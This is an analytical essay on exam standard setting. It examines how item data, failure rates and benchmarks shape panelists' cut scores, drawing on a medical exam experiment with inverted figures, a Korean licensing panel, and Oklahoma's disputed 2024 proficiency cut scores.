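Peabody reports a much more extreme case, which happened by accident during a real standard-setting exercise for a medical certification exam. The 46 physicians had all scored at least 540 on the exam's scale of 200 to 800. Like Peabody's other physicians, they worked alone online and answered each of the 120 items before rating it. They then saw the correct answer along with what they took to be the conditional p-value, and could revise the rating before going on to the next item. The figure was wrong:

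figure shown = 100 − correct conditional p-value

An item that 90% of borderline candidates would answer correctly appeared as one that only 10% would, and vice versa. Only items at exactly 50% kept their correct figures.

Peabody concludes that six physicians relied heavily on the false figures and that the others "ignored the feedback almost entirely". He argues that this limits the 2009 finding, because experts may follow data that are slightly wrong but reject data that are very wrong. This is reasonable, although he describes the earlier errors as relatively small, which fits the shifted figures better than the swapped ones.

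His own numbers only partly support it. The mean correlation between the physicians' ratings and the false figures was −0.10 before the physicians saw the figures and 0.21 afterwards. The correlation rose by 0.1 or more for 36 of the 46 physicians, rose by less for six, didn't change for one and fell for three. Six physicians ended with correlations above 0.6, the highest being 0.94, and two physicians' correlations rose by more than 1.0.

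Peabody attributes the overall rise to those six, but at least 30 of the other 40 physicians also had a rise of 0.1 or more. The six physicians' final correlations add up to 4.73, which leaves an average of about 0.12 for the other 40. If those 40 started close to the panel's average of −0.10, their correlations rose by about 0.2 on average, and they account for roughly three fifths of the total rise. A correlation of 0.12 is low, so most physicians didn't copy the figures, but most moved towards them, so it is hard to say they ignored them.

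Peabody also found no significant difference between the physicians' average first and final ratings. This test is poorly suited to inverted figures, which are too high for some items and too low for others. Suppose a physician rates one item 80 and another 30, then sees false figures of 20 and 70 and changes the ratings to 60 and 50. Both ratings have moved 20 points towards the false figures, but the average is still 55.

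The physicians changed their ratings by about six points per item, more than Peabody's other panels did. He ran two similar exercises with accurate figures, which allow a rough comparison. In one, 168 physicians each rated either an easy or a harder set of items. The other compared physicians who had scored very well on the exam with physicians who had barely passed. Where a table cell has two figures, they are for those two groups, in that order.

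| | Accurate figures, easy and harder items | Accurate figures, high scorers and bare passes | Inverted figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 168 | 81 | 46 |
| Mean correlation with the figures shown, before and after | 0.60, then 0.67 | 0.37, then 0.54 | −0.10, then 0.21 |
| Share whose correlation rose by 0.1 or more | 26% | 65% | 78% |
| Average change in rating, items answered correctly | 1.0 and 1.8 points | 2.2 and 2.4 points | 5.5 points |
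| Average change in rating, items answered wrongly | 4.6 and 5.3 points | 4.9 and 6.0 points | 6.7 points |

The larger rise with inverted figures doesn't mean that physicians trusted them more. Ratings that start out unrelated to a set of figures have more room to move towards them. The weight w allows for this. If ratings and figures vary equally from item to item, and a physician gives every figure the same weight, the correlation r changes as follows:

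r after = [(1 − w) × r before + w] / √[(1 − w)² + w² + 2w(1 − w) × r before]

By this formula, the mean correlations correspond to weights of about 0.11 and 0.18 for the accurate figures and 0.24 for the inverted ones. Without the six physicians who followed the figures most closely, the weight for the inverted figures falls to about 0.18. These weights are rough because the exercises used different items and physicians, and a mean correlation doesn't show the large differences between people. Still, they don't suggest that physicians discounted the inverted figures.

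The table also complicates Peabody's main finding, that physicians rely on the data mostly for items they answered wrongly. With accurate figures, physicians changed their ratings two to five times as much on those items as on items they answered correctly. With inverted figures, they changed their ratings by 6.7 points on items they answered wrongly and 5.5 points on items they answered correctly, so knowing the right answer gave them little protection against badly wrong figures.

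### Problems with the accidental experiment

One of the published correlations must be wrong. Each false figure is 100 minus the correct one, so a physician's correlation with the false figures should be the negative of their correlation with the correct figures. The final mean correlations fit this, at 0.21 and −0.20, but the starting means, −0.10 and −0.08, can't both be right.

If −0.08 is the correct value, the physicians' correlation with the false figures started at 0.08 and rose by only 0.13 on average. That is unlikely, because 36 physicians' correlations rose by at least 0.1, two of them by more than 1.0. Those minimum rises alone would average almost 0.12 across the panel, so nearly all the other correlations would have had to rise by the bare minimum. The −0.10 therefore seems more likely to be correct. Even a start of 0.08 would imply a weight of about 0.12, similar to the lower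 of the two weights for accurate figures.

A bigger problem is that the physicians saw feedback after every item, so they had seen a false figure for item 1 before they gave their "first" rating of item 2. The correct figures for the first two items were 93 and 80, but the physicians saw 7 and 20. Peabody thinks this probably made them sceptical of later feedback. But it could also have changed their idea of what borderline candidates find difficult, which would have shifted their later first ratings towards the false figures.

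That second possibility would explain why their first ratings were so poor. If the −0.10 is right, those ratings had a correlation of only about 0.10 with the items' actual difficulty, compared with 0.60 and 0.37 in the other two exercises. The same possibility would also mean that the before-and-after comparison understates the influence of the false figures. Comparing the earliest items with the latest ones could help decide between the two accounts, but Peabody reports averages over the whole test.

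Peabody acknowledges that the study also had no control group. If other physicians had rated the same 120 items with correct figures, he could have separated the effect of the inversion from peculiarities of the exam and its panelists. He could also have seen how much ratings change simply because physicians learn the correct answer. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) found that panelists gave significantly lower ratings to items they had answered wrongly, so physicians may well lower a rating when they learn of their mistake. That probably doesn't explain the rise in the correlation, because items that strong physicians get wrong tend to be hard for borderline candidates too, and lowering the ratings of hard items moves them away from the inverted figures.

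The evidence better supports Peabody's claim that the effect of false data "varies wildly by judge" than his claim that most physicians ignored it. The standard deviation of the physicians' correlations with the false figures rose from 0.13 to 0.32. In a panel of ten or fifteen, one or two members who copy the data could noticeably move the average, and an organiser who looked only at that average wouldn't detect them.

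### From item data to failure rates

Together, these experiments are good evidence that item data change panelists' ratings and that panelists are poor at telling accurate figures from false ones. The experiments all used medical exams, and they don't establish how much weight panelists should give the data. Organisers still have a strong reason to check their figures before a meeting, because they can't count on the panel to catch a mistake.

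It also weakens a more reassuring argument from *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores* (Margolis, 2011). The 18 panels in that study changed their cut scores after seeing performance data, but not in any systematic direction. Margolis took this as a sign that panelists weren't simply matching their judgments to the data. But panels that copied the data would show the same pattern if some had started above the level the data implied and others below it.

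Panelists may not rely on failure rates in the same way, because responding to a failure rate is a different task. A panelist can copy a conditional p-value straight onto the rating form, but can't enter a failure rate of 40% as a rating. The panelist first has to decide whether 40% is too high and how far the cut score should move.

The standard of accuracy also differs between item figures and failure rates. When a panelist follows a false item figure, the prediction gets worse, and researchers can measure by how much. Panelists can disagree about whether even an accurate failure rate justifies a lower cut score, because that depends on how they weigh the harm of failing competent people against the harm of passing incompetent ones.

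Panelists may also find a false failure rate harder to detect than a false figure for a single item. They can reread an item and ask whether a figure of 10% makes sense. To question a failure rate, they would need to know roughly how able the whole group of examinees is, which they can't learn from reading the test. They might therefore rely more on the organisers' figure. But many panelists have a rough idea of past pass rates and might question a surprising figure.

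The study closest to this question, Saunders and Linton's (1985) *The Effect of Examinee Pass/Fail Information on the Level of Passing Score*, used real pass and fail data. It compared the passing scores panelists set using a modified Angoff procedure with the scores the same panelists set after considering those data. Across seven cases, the average passing score didn't consistently rise or fall, but the spread among panelists consistently shrank because those with extreme scores tended to become more moderate. As with the inverted item figures, individuals' scores moved a good deal while the average stayed steady. Because the data were real, the study can't show whether these panelists would have followed a wrong failure rate just as readily.

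Researchers could adapt the false-data design to test directly how much panelists rely on the failure rate. They could randomly divide panelists into two groups, let both settle on provisional cut scores, and then tell one group that a given score would fail 20% of examinees and the other that it would fail 40%. The difference between the groups' final cut scores would measure that reliance. Organisers would have good reason to avoid this in an operational meeting, because one group would be helping to set a real pass mark using a false number.

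## Whether cut scores rise or fall after feedback

Hurtz and Auerbach's 2003 meta-analysis of Angoff studies found that cut scores tended to rise when panelists discussed their estimates and to fall when they saw normative data. Panels that started from a common definition of the borderline candidate and later discussed their estimates set the highest cut scores on average, and their panelists agreed most closely.

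Most Angoff panels see the data during or after their discussion. This evidence suggests that discussion raises a typical panel's cut score and the data then lower it. A researcher who measured only the change after the data were shown would report a fall, even if the final cut score were higher than the panelists' first private estimates.

The meta-analysis's overall result for normative data doesn't separate feedback on item difficulty from feedback on failure rates, so it can't show on its own that panels become more lenient when they learn how many people would fail.

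### Eighteen panels with no common direction

The main challenge to the meta-analysis is a 2014 study by Margolis and Clauser, who compared cut scores from 18 independent panels on three medical licensing exams before and after panelists saw item data. Every panel's cut score changed by a statistically significant amount. The panelists' cut scores generally moved closer together, and for most panels the change would have altered the failure rate by more than a trivial amount. But the changes had no systematic direction, as Margolis had reported in her dissertation. Peabody concludes that the study does not support the idea that feedback generally lowers cut scores.

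These panelists saw how each tenth of the examinees had done on each item and how many had chosen each wrong option. They were not shown failure rates, and the researchers worked out the effect on them afterwards. The study is good evidence that item data can change who passes, but it doesn't show how panelists respond to a failure rate.

Both findings could be true if data lead panels to move their cut scores towards a particular level rather than just lower them. In an invented example, the data imply a cut score of 60, and every panel moves 40% of the way there from its starting score.

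| | First cut scores of four panels | Changes after the data | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly strict panels | 70, 65, 65, 55 | −4, −2, −2, +2 | −1.5 |
| Evenly split panels | 70, 65, 55, 50 | −4, −2, +2, +4 | 0 |

All eight panels respond to the data in the same way. A review of studies of panels like those in the first row would conclude that data lower cut scores, while a study of the panels in the second row would find that every cut score changed, but in no consistent direction. If discussion tends to make panels stricter, panels that talk before they see the data will more often resemble those in the first row.

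Eighteen panels are also too few to rule out a moderate tendency. On a sign test, which counts only rises and falls, at least 14 of the 18 would have to move the same way for the result to be statistically significant. If data lowered the cut score in two panels out of three, 18 panels would produce 14 or more falls only about 23% of the time. The study is still strong evidence against the stronger claim that data almost always lower cut scores.

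### The level that item data imply

The kind of item data panelists see also affects whether the cut score rises or falls. The shares of all examinees who answered each item correctly add up to the examinees' average score, so panelists who adjust their ratings towards those shares move the cut score towards that average. On a licensing exam that nearly everyone passes, the average is well above the pass mark, so the cut score probably rises. Panelists who adjust towards conditional p-values move it towards the existing pass mark instead.

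The OCR experiment on fitness instructors' tests fits this pattern. In *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings*, Novaković (2008) reports that all the students who took Test 2 averaged 16 marks out of 28. The panel's first pass mark was higher, at 20, and it fell by one mark after the panelists saw the item data.

Changes to individual item ratings can also cancel out. Ricker (2006), in *Setting Cut-Scores*, describes a 1988 study by Norcini, Shea and Kanya in which panelists used the data about a quarter of the time. Their changes were small on average and tended to be to items they had first rated very easy or very hard. If panelists lower their highest ratings and raise their lowest ones, their ratings can become more accurate while the total hardly changes.

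Busch and Jaeger's 1990 study of the National Teacher Examinations provides more evidence about agreement and accuracy than about whether cut scores rise or fall. Panelists rated the items in up to three rounds and were shown item difficulties. According to Ricker, the repeated rounds reduced the variation in the panelists' cut scores, and the item difficulties brought their ratings closer to each other and to examinees' results. These changes can occur whether the average cut score rises, falls or stays the same.

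Panelists can also decide that the data describe the wrong people. In *Effect of Trainee Performance Data on Standard-Setting Judgments*, Prenner, McGaghie and colleagues asked 12 physicians to set a standard for a 35-item test on telemetry, the continuous monitoring of hospital patients' heart rhythms. The test was part of a mastery course, in which trainees who fall short get more training and retake the test until they pass. The panelists imagined a trainee who was well prepared to work safely with little or no supervision, rather than a borderline candidate. They rated every item, then immediately rated them all again after seeing what percentage of residents and cardiology fellows had answered each one correctly in a pilot.

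The average standard rose from 86.2% to 86.9%, which was not a significant change, and trainees needed 31 correct answers either way. The residents had averaged 73% and the fellows 81%, so panelists who moved towards the data would have lowered the standard. But the panelists knew that nobody in the pilot had taken the course. They also knew that failing would lead only to more training, so they had little reason to lower the standard out of sympathy.

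Although the average held steady, seven panelists raised their overall standard and three lowered it. One of those three changed 19 of the 35 ratings but lowered the overall standard by only half a percentage point. An average of 97.5% of the trainees had correctly answered the four items whose ratings rose most, compared with 49.5% for the four whose ratings fell most. The panelists apparently used the data to correct their ratings of individual items without treating the trainees' overall performance as a guide to the standard.

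At that standard, 28 of the 30 residents and all 14 fellows in the pilot would have failed. The panelists saw results for each item but not how many people would fail, so the study can't show whether they would have kept the standard at 31 after learning that it would fail 95% of the group.

### A fall over five rounds in Korea

A Korean panel lowered its cut score much further, and it did see the overall result. *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* (Kim, Kang and Park, 2022) analyses a trial of new ways to set the pass mark for the Korean Medical Licensing Examination. The written exam has a fixed overall pass mark of 60% (192 of 320 items) and a minimum score in each subject. In January 2022, a week after 3,305 candidates had taken it, 14 physicians met for two days and judged, yes or no, whether a borderline candidate would get each item right.

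Before each vote after the first, the panelists saw and discussed the previous round's results, including the average cut score and the estimated pass rate. The table shows pass rates converted to failure rates.

| Round | Discussion since the previous vote | Average cut score | Standard error | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 217.4 | 4.45 | 11.8% |
| 2 | 90 minutes | 206.6 | 2.20 | 7.1% |
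| 3 | 40 minutes | 200.4 | 1.22 | 5.4% |
| 4 | 20 minutes | 199.6 | 1.05 | 5.2% |
| 5 | 20 minutes | 198.7 | 0.91 | 4.9% |

The cut score fell from 67.8% to 61.9% of the items. If the panel's cuts had been used to decide results, about 230 more candidates would have passed under the last-round cut than under the first-round cut.

The failure rate may not have caused this fall, because the panelists heard their colleagues' views in the same breaks in which they saw their results. The cut score also fell less after shorter discussions, dropping by 10.9 marks after the 90-minute discussion and by less than one mark after each of the two 20-minute ones. The panelists almost certainly knew the 60% rule too, and their final cut score was only six marks above it.

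The panel had considered failure rates before the first round, so that round isn't a baseline free of their influence. In a preliminary Hofstee exercise, the highest failure rate the panelists would accept was 11.3%. Their first item-by-item judgments then produced a cut score that would have failed 11.8% of examinees.

The panelists repeated the Hofstee exercise after Round 2. Their highest acceptable failure rate had fallen slightly, to 10.1%, while their highest acceptable cut score had fallen from 70.4% to 66.7%. They may have accepted a lower maximum cut score because they had learned how many candidates a high one would fail, although discussing the items could have had the same effect. Their limit on failures can't explain the whole fall in the panel's actual cut score, because the Round 2 cut score was already well within that limit and the panel still lowered it by almost eight more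 marks over the next three rounds.

The yes-or-no format may have made the shift larger. In experiments that Ricker reviews, Chinn and Hertz (2002) found that panelists who answered yes or no were influenced far more by data than panelists who estimated percentages, and that their cut scores were less stable from round to round. Switching one answer from yes to no lowers a panelist's cut score by a whole mark, while lowering an estimate from 70% to 60% lowers it by only a tenth. Between the first two rounds, the Korean panelists switched a net average of about 11 of their 320 answers from yes to no.

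### Panels that saw failure rates

To isolate the effect of showing panelists a failure rate, researchers need two similar groups that have had the same discussion and seen the same item data. Only one group then sees the failure rate, and both rate again. Without the other group, researchers can't tell how far the cut score would have moved just because panelists had another chance to revise.

| Study | What panelists saw or did between ratings | What happened to the cut score | Could it isolate the effect of a failure rate? |
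|---|---|---|---|
| Busch and Jaeger | Discussion and item difficulty | Panelists' cut scores moved closer together | No, the data were about items |
| Margolis and Clauser | Item data | Changed in all 18 panels, in no consistent direction | No, the data were about items |
| Prenner and colleagues | Item data from untrained trainees | 86.2%, then 86.9% | No, the data were about items |
| Kim and colleagues | Colleagues' judgments, discussion and pass rates | 67.8%, falling to 61.9% | No, everything arrived together |
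| South Carolina's reading panel | Impact data and table leaders' explanations | Median bookmark moved from page 10 to page 6 | No, both came before the final round |
| Saunders and Linton | Pass and fail data | No consistent rise or fall across seven cases | Partly, but the same panelists served as their own comparison |

None of these studies compares panelists who saw a failure rate with similar panelists who didn't. Saunders and Linton come closest, and their results don't support the expectation that failure rates consistently make panels more lenient. South Carolina's panel did become more lenient, but it is only one panel.

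Two studies cited by Prenner and colleagues suggest that good results can lead panels to raise a standard. In the first, physicians set a standard for inserting central venous catheters, tubes placed in a large vein. They raised it slightly after seeing trainees' baseline results, but the change didn't affect how many trainees passed. In the later study, physicians raised the standard substantially after learning that trainees' scores before training had improved over the years and that many trainees already met the standard. Panelists who saw a very low failure rate would probably respond similarly, although these physicians may also have been responding to the improvement itself.

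Changes in panelists' ratings at NAEP's main standard-setting meetings in 1992 are not evidence about impact data. The feedback that the National Academies' *Setting Achievement Levels* (2017) lists for Rounds 2 and 3 does not include the share of pupils who would reach each level. Before Round 2, panelists saw how their average ratings compared with their colleagues', along with item difficulty data that they were told to use as a reality check. Before Round 3, each panelist learned which items they had rated differently from others of similar difficulty.

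The NAEP panelists' evaluations give another reason to be cautious about before-and-after comparisons. About 35% of the reading panelists and 18% of the mathematics panelists felt at least somewhat coerced to change their ratings in Round 2, as did about 22% and 19% in Round 3. The organisers had not tried to coerce anyone, but some panelists evidently took the feedback as a hint about what their ratings should be. A comparison group that gets another round without seeing a failure rate would help to separate this pressure from the effect of the failure rate itself.

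Bookmark programmes could run such a comparison without false data. After Round 2, organisers could show the impact data to a random half of the tables, have every table rate again, and then show the data to the other half before a final round. The two halves would have to stay apart until then. Panelists at the same table influence each other, so the number of tables would matter more than the number of people. South Carolina's five tables would be too few, but a state that sets standards for several grades and subjects in the same summer could combine the results.

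### How far the failure rate moves

The same change in a cut score can affect many examinees or very few, depending on how many have scores near the cut. The slope of the cumulative score distribution at the cut measures how concentrated scores are there. On the earlier invented test, with a mean of 72 and a standard deviation of 10, moving a cut near the middle of the distribution would affect more examinees than moving one in the lower tail by the same amount.

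| Starting cut score | Failure rate | Failure rate after lowering the cut by 5 marks | Marks needed to pass 4 more examinees in every 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 42% | 24% | About 1 |
| 57 | 6.7% | 2.3% | About 4.3 |

Lowering the cut score by five marks passes another 18 examinees in every 100 when the cut is near the middle of the distribution, and about four when it is in the tail. The last column shows how far a panel would have to lower its cut if it saw the failure rate and wanted it to be four percentage points lower. It would need to lower the cut by one mark near the middle but by more than four in the tail, which is a much larger change in what it expects of a borderline candidate.

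In the Korean figures, each mark taken off the cut score reduced the failure rate by less as the cut fell. The reduction was about 0.43 percentage points per mark between 217 and 206 marks, and about 0.28 points per mark between 206 and 200. By the later rounds, lowering the cut further would have passed only a few more candidates, which may be one reason the panelists stopped.

Studies that report only the change in marks or only the change in the failure rate are therefore hard to compare. A panel may change few results by moving its cut score a long way in the tail of the score distribution, but many by moving it slightly near the middle. Wyse (2009), in *A Comprehensive Item Response Theory Framework for Evaluating Standard Setting*, examined a related problem in NAEP data by estimating how far panelists' ratings might misrepresent the cut scores they had in mind. These errors could greatly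 change the percentage of students above an individual panelist's cut score. For the whole group's cut scores, the effect was mostly small, but it was larger at the Basic level.

Wyse also found that these errors were more of a concern in the early rounds. Some of the change in cut scores between rounds may therefore come from panelists learning to express a standard they already held, rather than changing their minds. A panelist who rates inconsistently in Round 1 and more carefully in Round 2 could produce a different cut score without learning anything from the data.

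The timing of the data also affects how large a shift researchers see. South Carolina's panel made nearly all of its changes in the last round, a counterexample to the Center for Assessment's warning that data shown late may have little effect. Korea's panel made most of its changes early, but that was also when it held most of its discussion and first saw the pass rate. Separating the effect of timing from that of content would require panels that see the same data at different points in otherwise identical meetings.

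A before-and-after comparison can also miss the effect of early data. If panelists know the failure rate before Round 1, they may allow for it in their first ratings and then have little reason to change them. The study would show almost no shift, even if the panelists would have set a very different cut score without knowing the failure rate.

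## Oklahoma's 2024 cut scores and the choice of comparison figures

A panelist who learns that a proposed cut score would fail half of examinees can't easily judge whether that is too many without a second figure, such as last year's failure rate. *Oklahoma 2024 Standard Setting Evaluation Report*, by Davis-Becker, Buckendahl and colleagues, distinguishes between giving a panel estimated pass rates alone and giving them with benchmarks, which are outside reference points such as past results or results from another test. The report concerns cut scores that Oklahoma adopted in 2024, which almost doubled the share of fourth graders counted as proficient in English.

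### What the panels saw in 2017 and 2024

In 2015, far more Oklahoma fourth graders were proficient in English by the state's test than by NAEP. Several states call such a difference an "honesty gap". In 2017 Oklahoma tried to close the gap by aligning its tests with NAEP, the ACT and the SAT, and its new cut scores brought its proficiency rates close to NAEP's. News From The States reports that national standards were integral to those cut scores. Davis-Becker and colleagues asked for the 2017 technical report but never received it, so they could establish the policy goal but not which figures the panelists saw.

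The 2024 meeting is much better documented. Cognia, the state's testing contractor, convened 66 educators that June, according to its *2024 Oklahoma Standard Setting Report* (2024). They sat in six panels, each responsible for English or mathematics in two grades. As in a Bookmark meeting, they worked through a booklet of items ordered by difficulty. They matched each item to the written description of Basic, Proficient or Advanced performance that best fitted its demands, rather than imagining a borderline candidate. The cut score for Proficient was the difficulty at which a panel's matches changed from Basic to Proficient, calculated with a statistical model.

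After Round 1, the panelists discussed the items they disagreed about. Before Round 2, they saw what Cognia called content-based benchmarks, which were estimates of where the cut scores might fall. Specialists from Cognia and the state education department had matched the same items before the meeting, and Cognia had calculated the estimates from their matches. Facilitators told the panelists that the benchmarks were "for their consideration, and not to influence their judgments". This instruction is hard to follow, because a panelist who changes a match after considering a benchmark has let it influence the judgment.

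Cognia also checked the panelists against the specialists' matches. It flagged those who agreed least as statistically unusual and had their notes reviewed, but excluded nobody.

The panels saw impact data only after their third and final round, so they could comment on the figures but no longer change their matches. Cognia had calculated proficiency rates under the old cut scores and had the state's latest NAEP results. Davis-Becker and colleagues found no evidence that the panelists saw either set of figures.

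### The new cut scores

Cognia applied the old cut scores, the specialists' benchmarks and the new cut scores to the same students' results from spring 2024. Any differences between the first three rows of the table therefore come only from the cut scores. The last row shows the range across Arkansas, Colorado, Kansas, Missouri, New Mexico and Texas, the states Davis-Becker and colleagues used for comparison.

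| Share at Proficient or above | Grade 4 English | Grade 8 English | Grade 4 mathematics | Grade 8 mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cut scores, from 2017 | 24.3% | 17.5% | 33.7% | 15.0% |
| Specialists' benchmarks | 54.7% | 30.1% | 38.8% | 23.5% |
| New cut scores, from 2024 | 47.2% | 39.6% | 39.8% | 24.4% |
| Oklahoma's NAEP results, 2022 | 24% | 21% | 27% | 16% |
| Neighbouring states' own tests, 2024 | 36–51% | 21–56% | 26–46% | 19–56% |

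Across all six grades, the final cut scores raised the proficiency rate by 14 to 23 percentage points in English and by 4 to 10 in mathematics. But in grade 6 mathematics, the share of students at the lowest level also rose, from 33.4% to 41.7%, because the new cut score for Basic was stricter than the old one.

The only benchmarks the panelists saw were more lenient than the old cut scores in every grade and subject. NAEP results would have pointed towards a stricter standard in all four columns of the table. The choice of benchmark could therefore have affected whether panelists thought their matches were too strict or too lenient.

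It is unclear how much the specialists' benchmarks influenced the panelists. In mathematics, the panels' proficiency rates were within about one percentage point of the benchmark rates in five of the six grades. The panelists may have followed the benchmarks, or they may have read the descriptions the same way the specialists did. In English, the two sets of rates differed by 4 to 21 points, so those panels clearly didn't just copy the benchmarks. The Round 1 cut scores, set before the panelists saw the benchmarks, would help settle the question, but Davis-Becker and colleagues couldn't obtain them.

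### How panelists judged a pass rate on its own

When Cognia showed the panels their impact data, it asked whether the share of students at each level should be lower, about the same or higher. None of the 11 panelists on the grade 4 English panel wanted fewer students at Proficient or Advanced, and four wanted more at Proficient. They might have answered differently if they had known that the old cut score would have given a proficiency rate of 24.3% instead of 47.2%. Of the 12 panelists for grade 8 mathematics, eight wanted more students at Proficient and none wanted fewer, even though their cut score had already raised the proficiency rate from 15.0% to 24.4%.

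These answers are ambiguous, because a teacher who wants more proficient students may be hoping for better learning rather than a lower cut score. One mathematics panelist called the questions difficult to answer and objected that changing the percentages would lower the level students ought to reach.

A comparison between grades had a much clearer effect. The grade 5 English cut score put 59.2% of students at Proficient or above. After the main meeting, ten members of the three English panels met to compare the grades. They first agreed that proficiency was harder to reach in grade 5 than in grade 4, then saw that the grade 4 rate was only 47.2%. They recommended a large adjustment, and Cognia raised the grade 5 cut score until the rate fell to 45.9%.

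This is the best evidence from Oklahoma that a comparison can change how panelists interpret a pass rate. But comparing grades with each other can only make them consistent, and couldn't have shown the panelists that the rates in all six grades were well above their old levels.

### Approval and reversal

The education department considered adjusting the results for policy reasons but decided against it. The Commission for Educational Quality and Accountability, which is responsible for cut scores under state law, approved the results on July 10, 2024. According to Davis-Becker and colleagues, the commission had no part in the process until then, and it saw the results without the comparisons in Cognia's report. In August, Oklahoma Voice ran a headline about changes the department had "quietly made". Others complained that nobody had explained the new cut scores before the state released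 the test results.

Oklahoma had introduced new academic standards for English in 2021 and for mathematics in 2022, which Cognia gives as the reason for setting new cut scores. A department official told the evaluators that the cut scores were meant to represent educators' opinions. According to the headline of a later Oklahoma Voice story, officials had wanted to avoid a "thumb on the scale". That is a reasonable argument against showing panelists NAEP results, which would have pushed them towards a standard that officials had chosen. It is less convincing as a defence of what the department did, because the department still gave panelists a comparison that its own specialists had helped to make.

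Davis-Becker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the commission should have taken part from the start, as the law implied. They also concluded that no policy goal beyond the written descriptions had guided the panels, and that the honesty gap had therefore returned. They considered the method acceptable and declined to say which cut scores were right. They said the commission could adjust the cut scores for 2025, wait until 2026, or keep them and explain the policy behind them.

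News From The States reported that Nellie Sanders, who had been on the commission in 2024, called limiting the gap "probably the most substantial thing we could do to course correct". In spring 2025, the commission voted to restore the 2023 cut scores. *Understanding Oklahoma's 2025 Assessment Results* (2025), from the Office of Educational Quality and Accountability, says this was done to align the tests with benchmarks like NAEP, close the honesty gap, and ensure that proficient students are on track for college and careers. The office warned that proficiency rates might fall from their 2024 levels even though achievement had not fallen.

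The commission approved the new cut scores without the comparison figures and rejected them once it had those figures. This suggests the comparison mattered to the commission, and possibly to the panels too. However, there were months of public argument between the two votes, and the commission may have been responding to that.

### How much the missing benchmark explains

Solid figures from the department's own contractor show that the new cut scores raised proficiency rates and widened the gap with NAEP. The cause is an inference, because the evaluators had little access to the people and documents that could have confirmed it. Current department staff didn't respond to their invitations or declined them, while the state's technical advisers, Cognia's staff and the meeting's observers cited nondisclosure agreements. The evaluators acknowledge that they had to treat gaps in the technical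 report as gaps in the design of the process. The commission's own office had also hired them, which is a reason for some caution about their conclusion that the commission should have had a larger role.

Easier written expectations probably do not explain the rise in English proficiency rates. Davis-Becker and colleagues compared the 2017 and 2024 descriptions of Proficient in English for grades 3 to 6. They matched 48 of the 52 expectations from 2017, judged one to be higher in 2024 and none to be lower, and found no match for the other three. In mathematics, where proficiency rates rose less, they judged 11 of 67 expectations across grades 3 to 8 to be lower and eight to be higher.

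The whole change can't be attributed to the missing NAEP comparison, because other explanations are possible. The 2024 test was the first to align fully with the new standards, and the descriptions were more detailed. The panelists, their training and the method may also have differed from those of 2017. In 2024, 18 of the 31 English panelists had taught for five years or less, compared with ten of the 35 mathematics panelists. Less experienced teachers might match items to the descriptions differently, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

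The panels saw the impact data after their last round of voting, so if Cognia had added NAEP results to that data, the panels' own cut scores would not have changed. NAEP results could have influenced the panels only if the panels had seen them earlier or voted again.

### Which comparison to show

Neighbouring states' rates were a reasonable benchmark as well as NAEP, since Oklahoma law requires the state's tests to be comparable with those of other states. The new grade 4 English rate of 47.2% was almost twice the NAEP figure but fell between Missouri's 46% and Texas's 51%. Under the old cut scores, Oklahoma's English rates would have been lower than those of all six neighbours in every grade. A panel that saw only the neighbours' rates could easily have decided that the old standard was too strict, the opposite of the conclusion drawn from NAEP.

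Neighbouring states' students may differ in ability, however, so similar pass rates don't imply similar standards. Comparing each state's pass rate with its own NAEP rate partly allows for this. In 2024, English pass rates in the comparison states were on average 15 percentage points above their NAEP rates, while Oklahoma's was 22 points above. In mathematics, the average gap was 5 points and Oklahoma's was 8. By this measure, Oklahoma's new standard was more lenient than its neighbours', but by much less than its gap with NAEP alone would suggest.

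The Center for Assessment recommends choosing comparison data that fit the state's definition of each performance level. The case for using NAEP in Oklahoma is mixed by this test. The state defines Proficient as mastery of grade-level material and readiness for the next grade, while NAEP Proficient requires competency over "challenging subject matter". Oklahoma's definitions mention challenging material only at the Advanced level. The Center also notes that state and NAEP rates are not strictly comparable and may differ for valid reasons.

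Its advice more clearly supports showing the old cut score or past results, which it says may help panelists when the old and new tests cover similar content. Oklahoma's technical advisers had considered the changes to the standards so minor that the state might not need new cut scores. The old rates would have shown panelists how far they were departing from the existing standard, without requiring the state to decide that NAEP's standard was the right one. But the old rates weren't neutral either, because they would have drawn panelists towards a standard that officials had designed to match NAEP.

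The Center warns that comparison data without a clear purpose can confuse panelists, and that presenting the data as "some more information for you to consider" isn't enough. Oklahoma's facilitators introduced the specialists' benchmarks in much the same way. The Center says panelists are likely to give a comparison more weight if the facilitator connects it to the state's priorities, so organisers need to decide beforehand how much influence they want it to have.

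The format also matters. The Center expects more discomfort if panelists see NAEP rates beside their own results than if they see a benchmark built into the rating materials. The "historical bookmark" proposed in CLEAR's exam review is built in this way, and would have suited Oklahoma's panels, who already worked from an item booklet. This advice comes from professional experience, not experiments. A state could test it by randomly assigning panelists to see either its old pass rate or its neighbours' rates, then comparing the cut scores they set.

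## Arguments for and against showing panels the failure rate

Oklahoma's panels learned how many students would count as proficient only when they could no longer change their votes. Specialists disagree about whether withholding the figure until then protects a panel's judgment or deprives it of information it needs. Fabrey, Dwyer and colleagues (2018) wrote *Standard Setting Overview for Credentialing Programs* for the Institute for Credentialing Excellence, a professional organisation for people who run certification and licensing programmes. They describe showing panelists the pass rate as common practice, "although not universally endorsed by testing experts".

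### Finding mistakes

Panelists often misjudge how hard items are, and a strange failure rate can reveal errors they missed when judging items one at a time. Ricker argues that without impact data, no one can tell whether an Angoff cut score is realistic. Using ten published criteria, she gave the method a 2 on a three-point scale for sensitivity to examinees' performance. She would raise that to a 3 if panels saw impact data, provided the standard kept its intended meaning. Fabrey and colleagues say that if a cut score passed everyone or no one, the organisation would almost certainly adjust it or run a new study.

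Less extreme rates are harder to interpret, because a high failure rate can also come from weak examinees or from a standard that is rightly demanding. How worrying it is depends on how often a sound panel would produce the same rate. Suppose one panel in ten misunderstands the borderline candidate, and half of those panels set a cut score that fails more than 40% of examinees. If only 5% of sound panels would fail that many, Bayes' rule gives:

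P(misunderstanding, given a failure rate above 40%) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 53%

If the exam is so hard that 20% of sound panels would fail that many, the probability drops to 22%. Either figure is a good reason to recheck the items, but not to lower the cut score unless the recheck finds a mistake.

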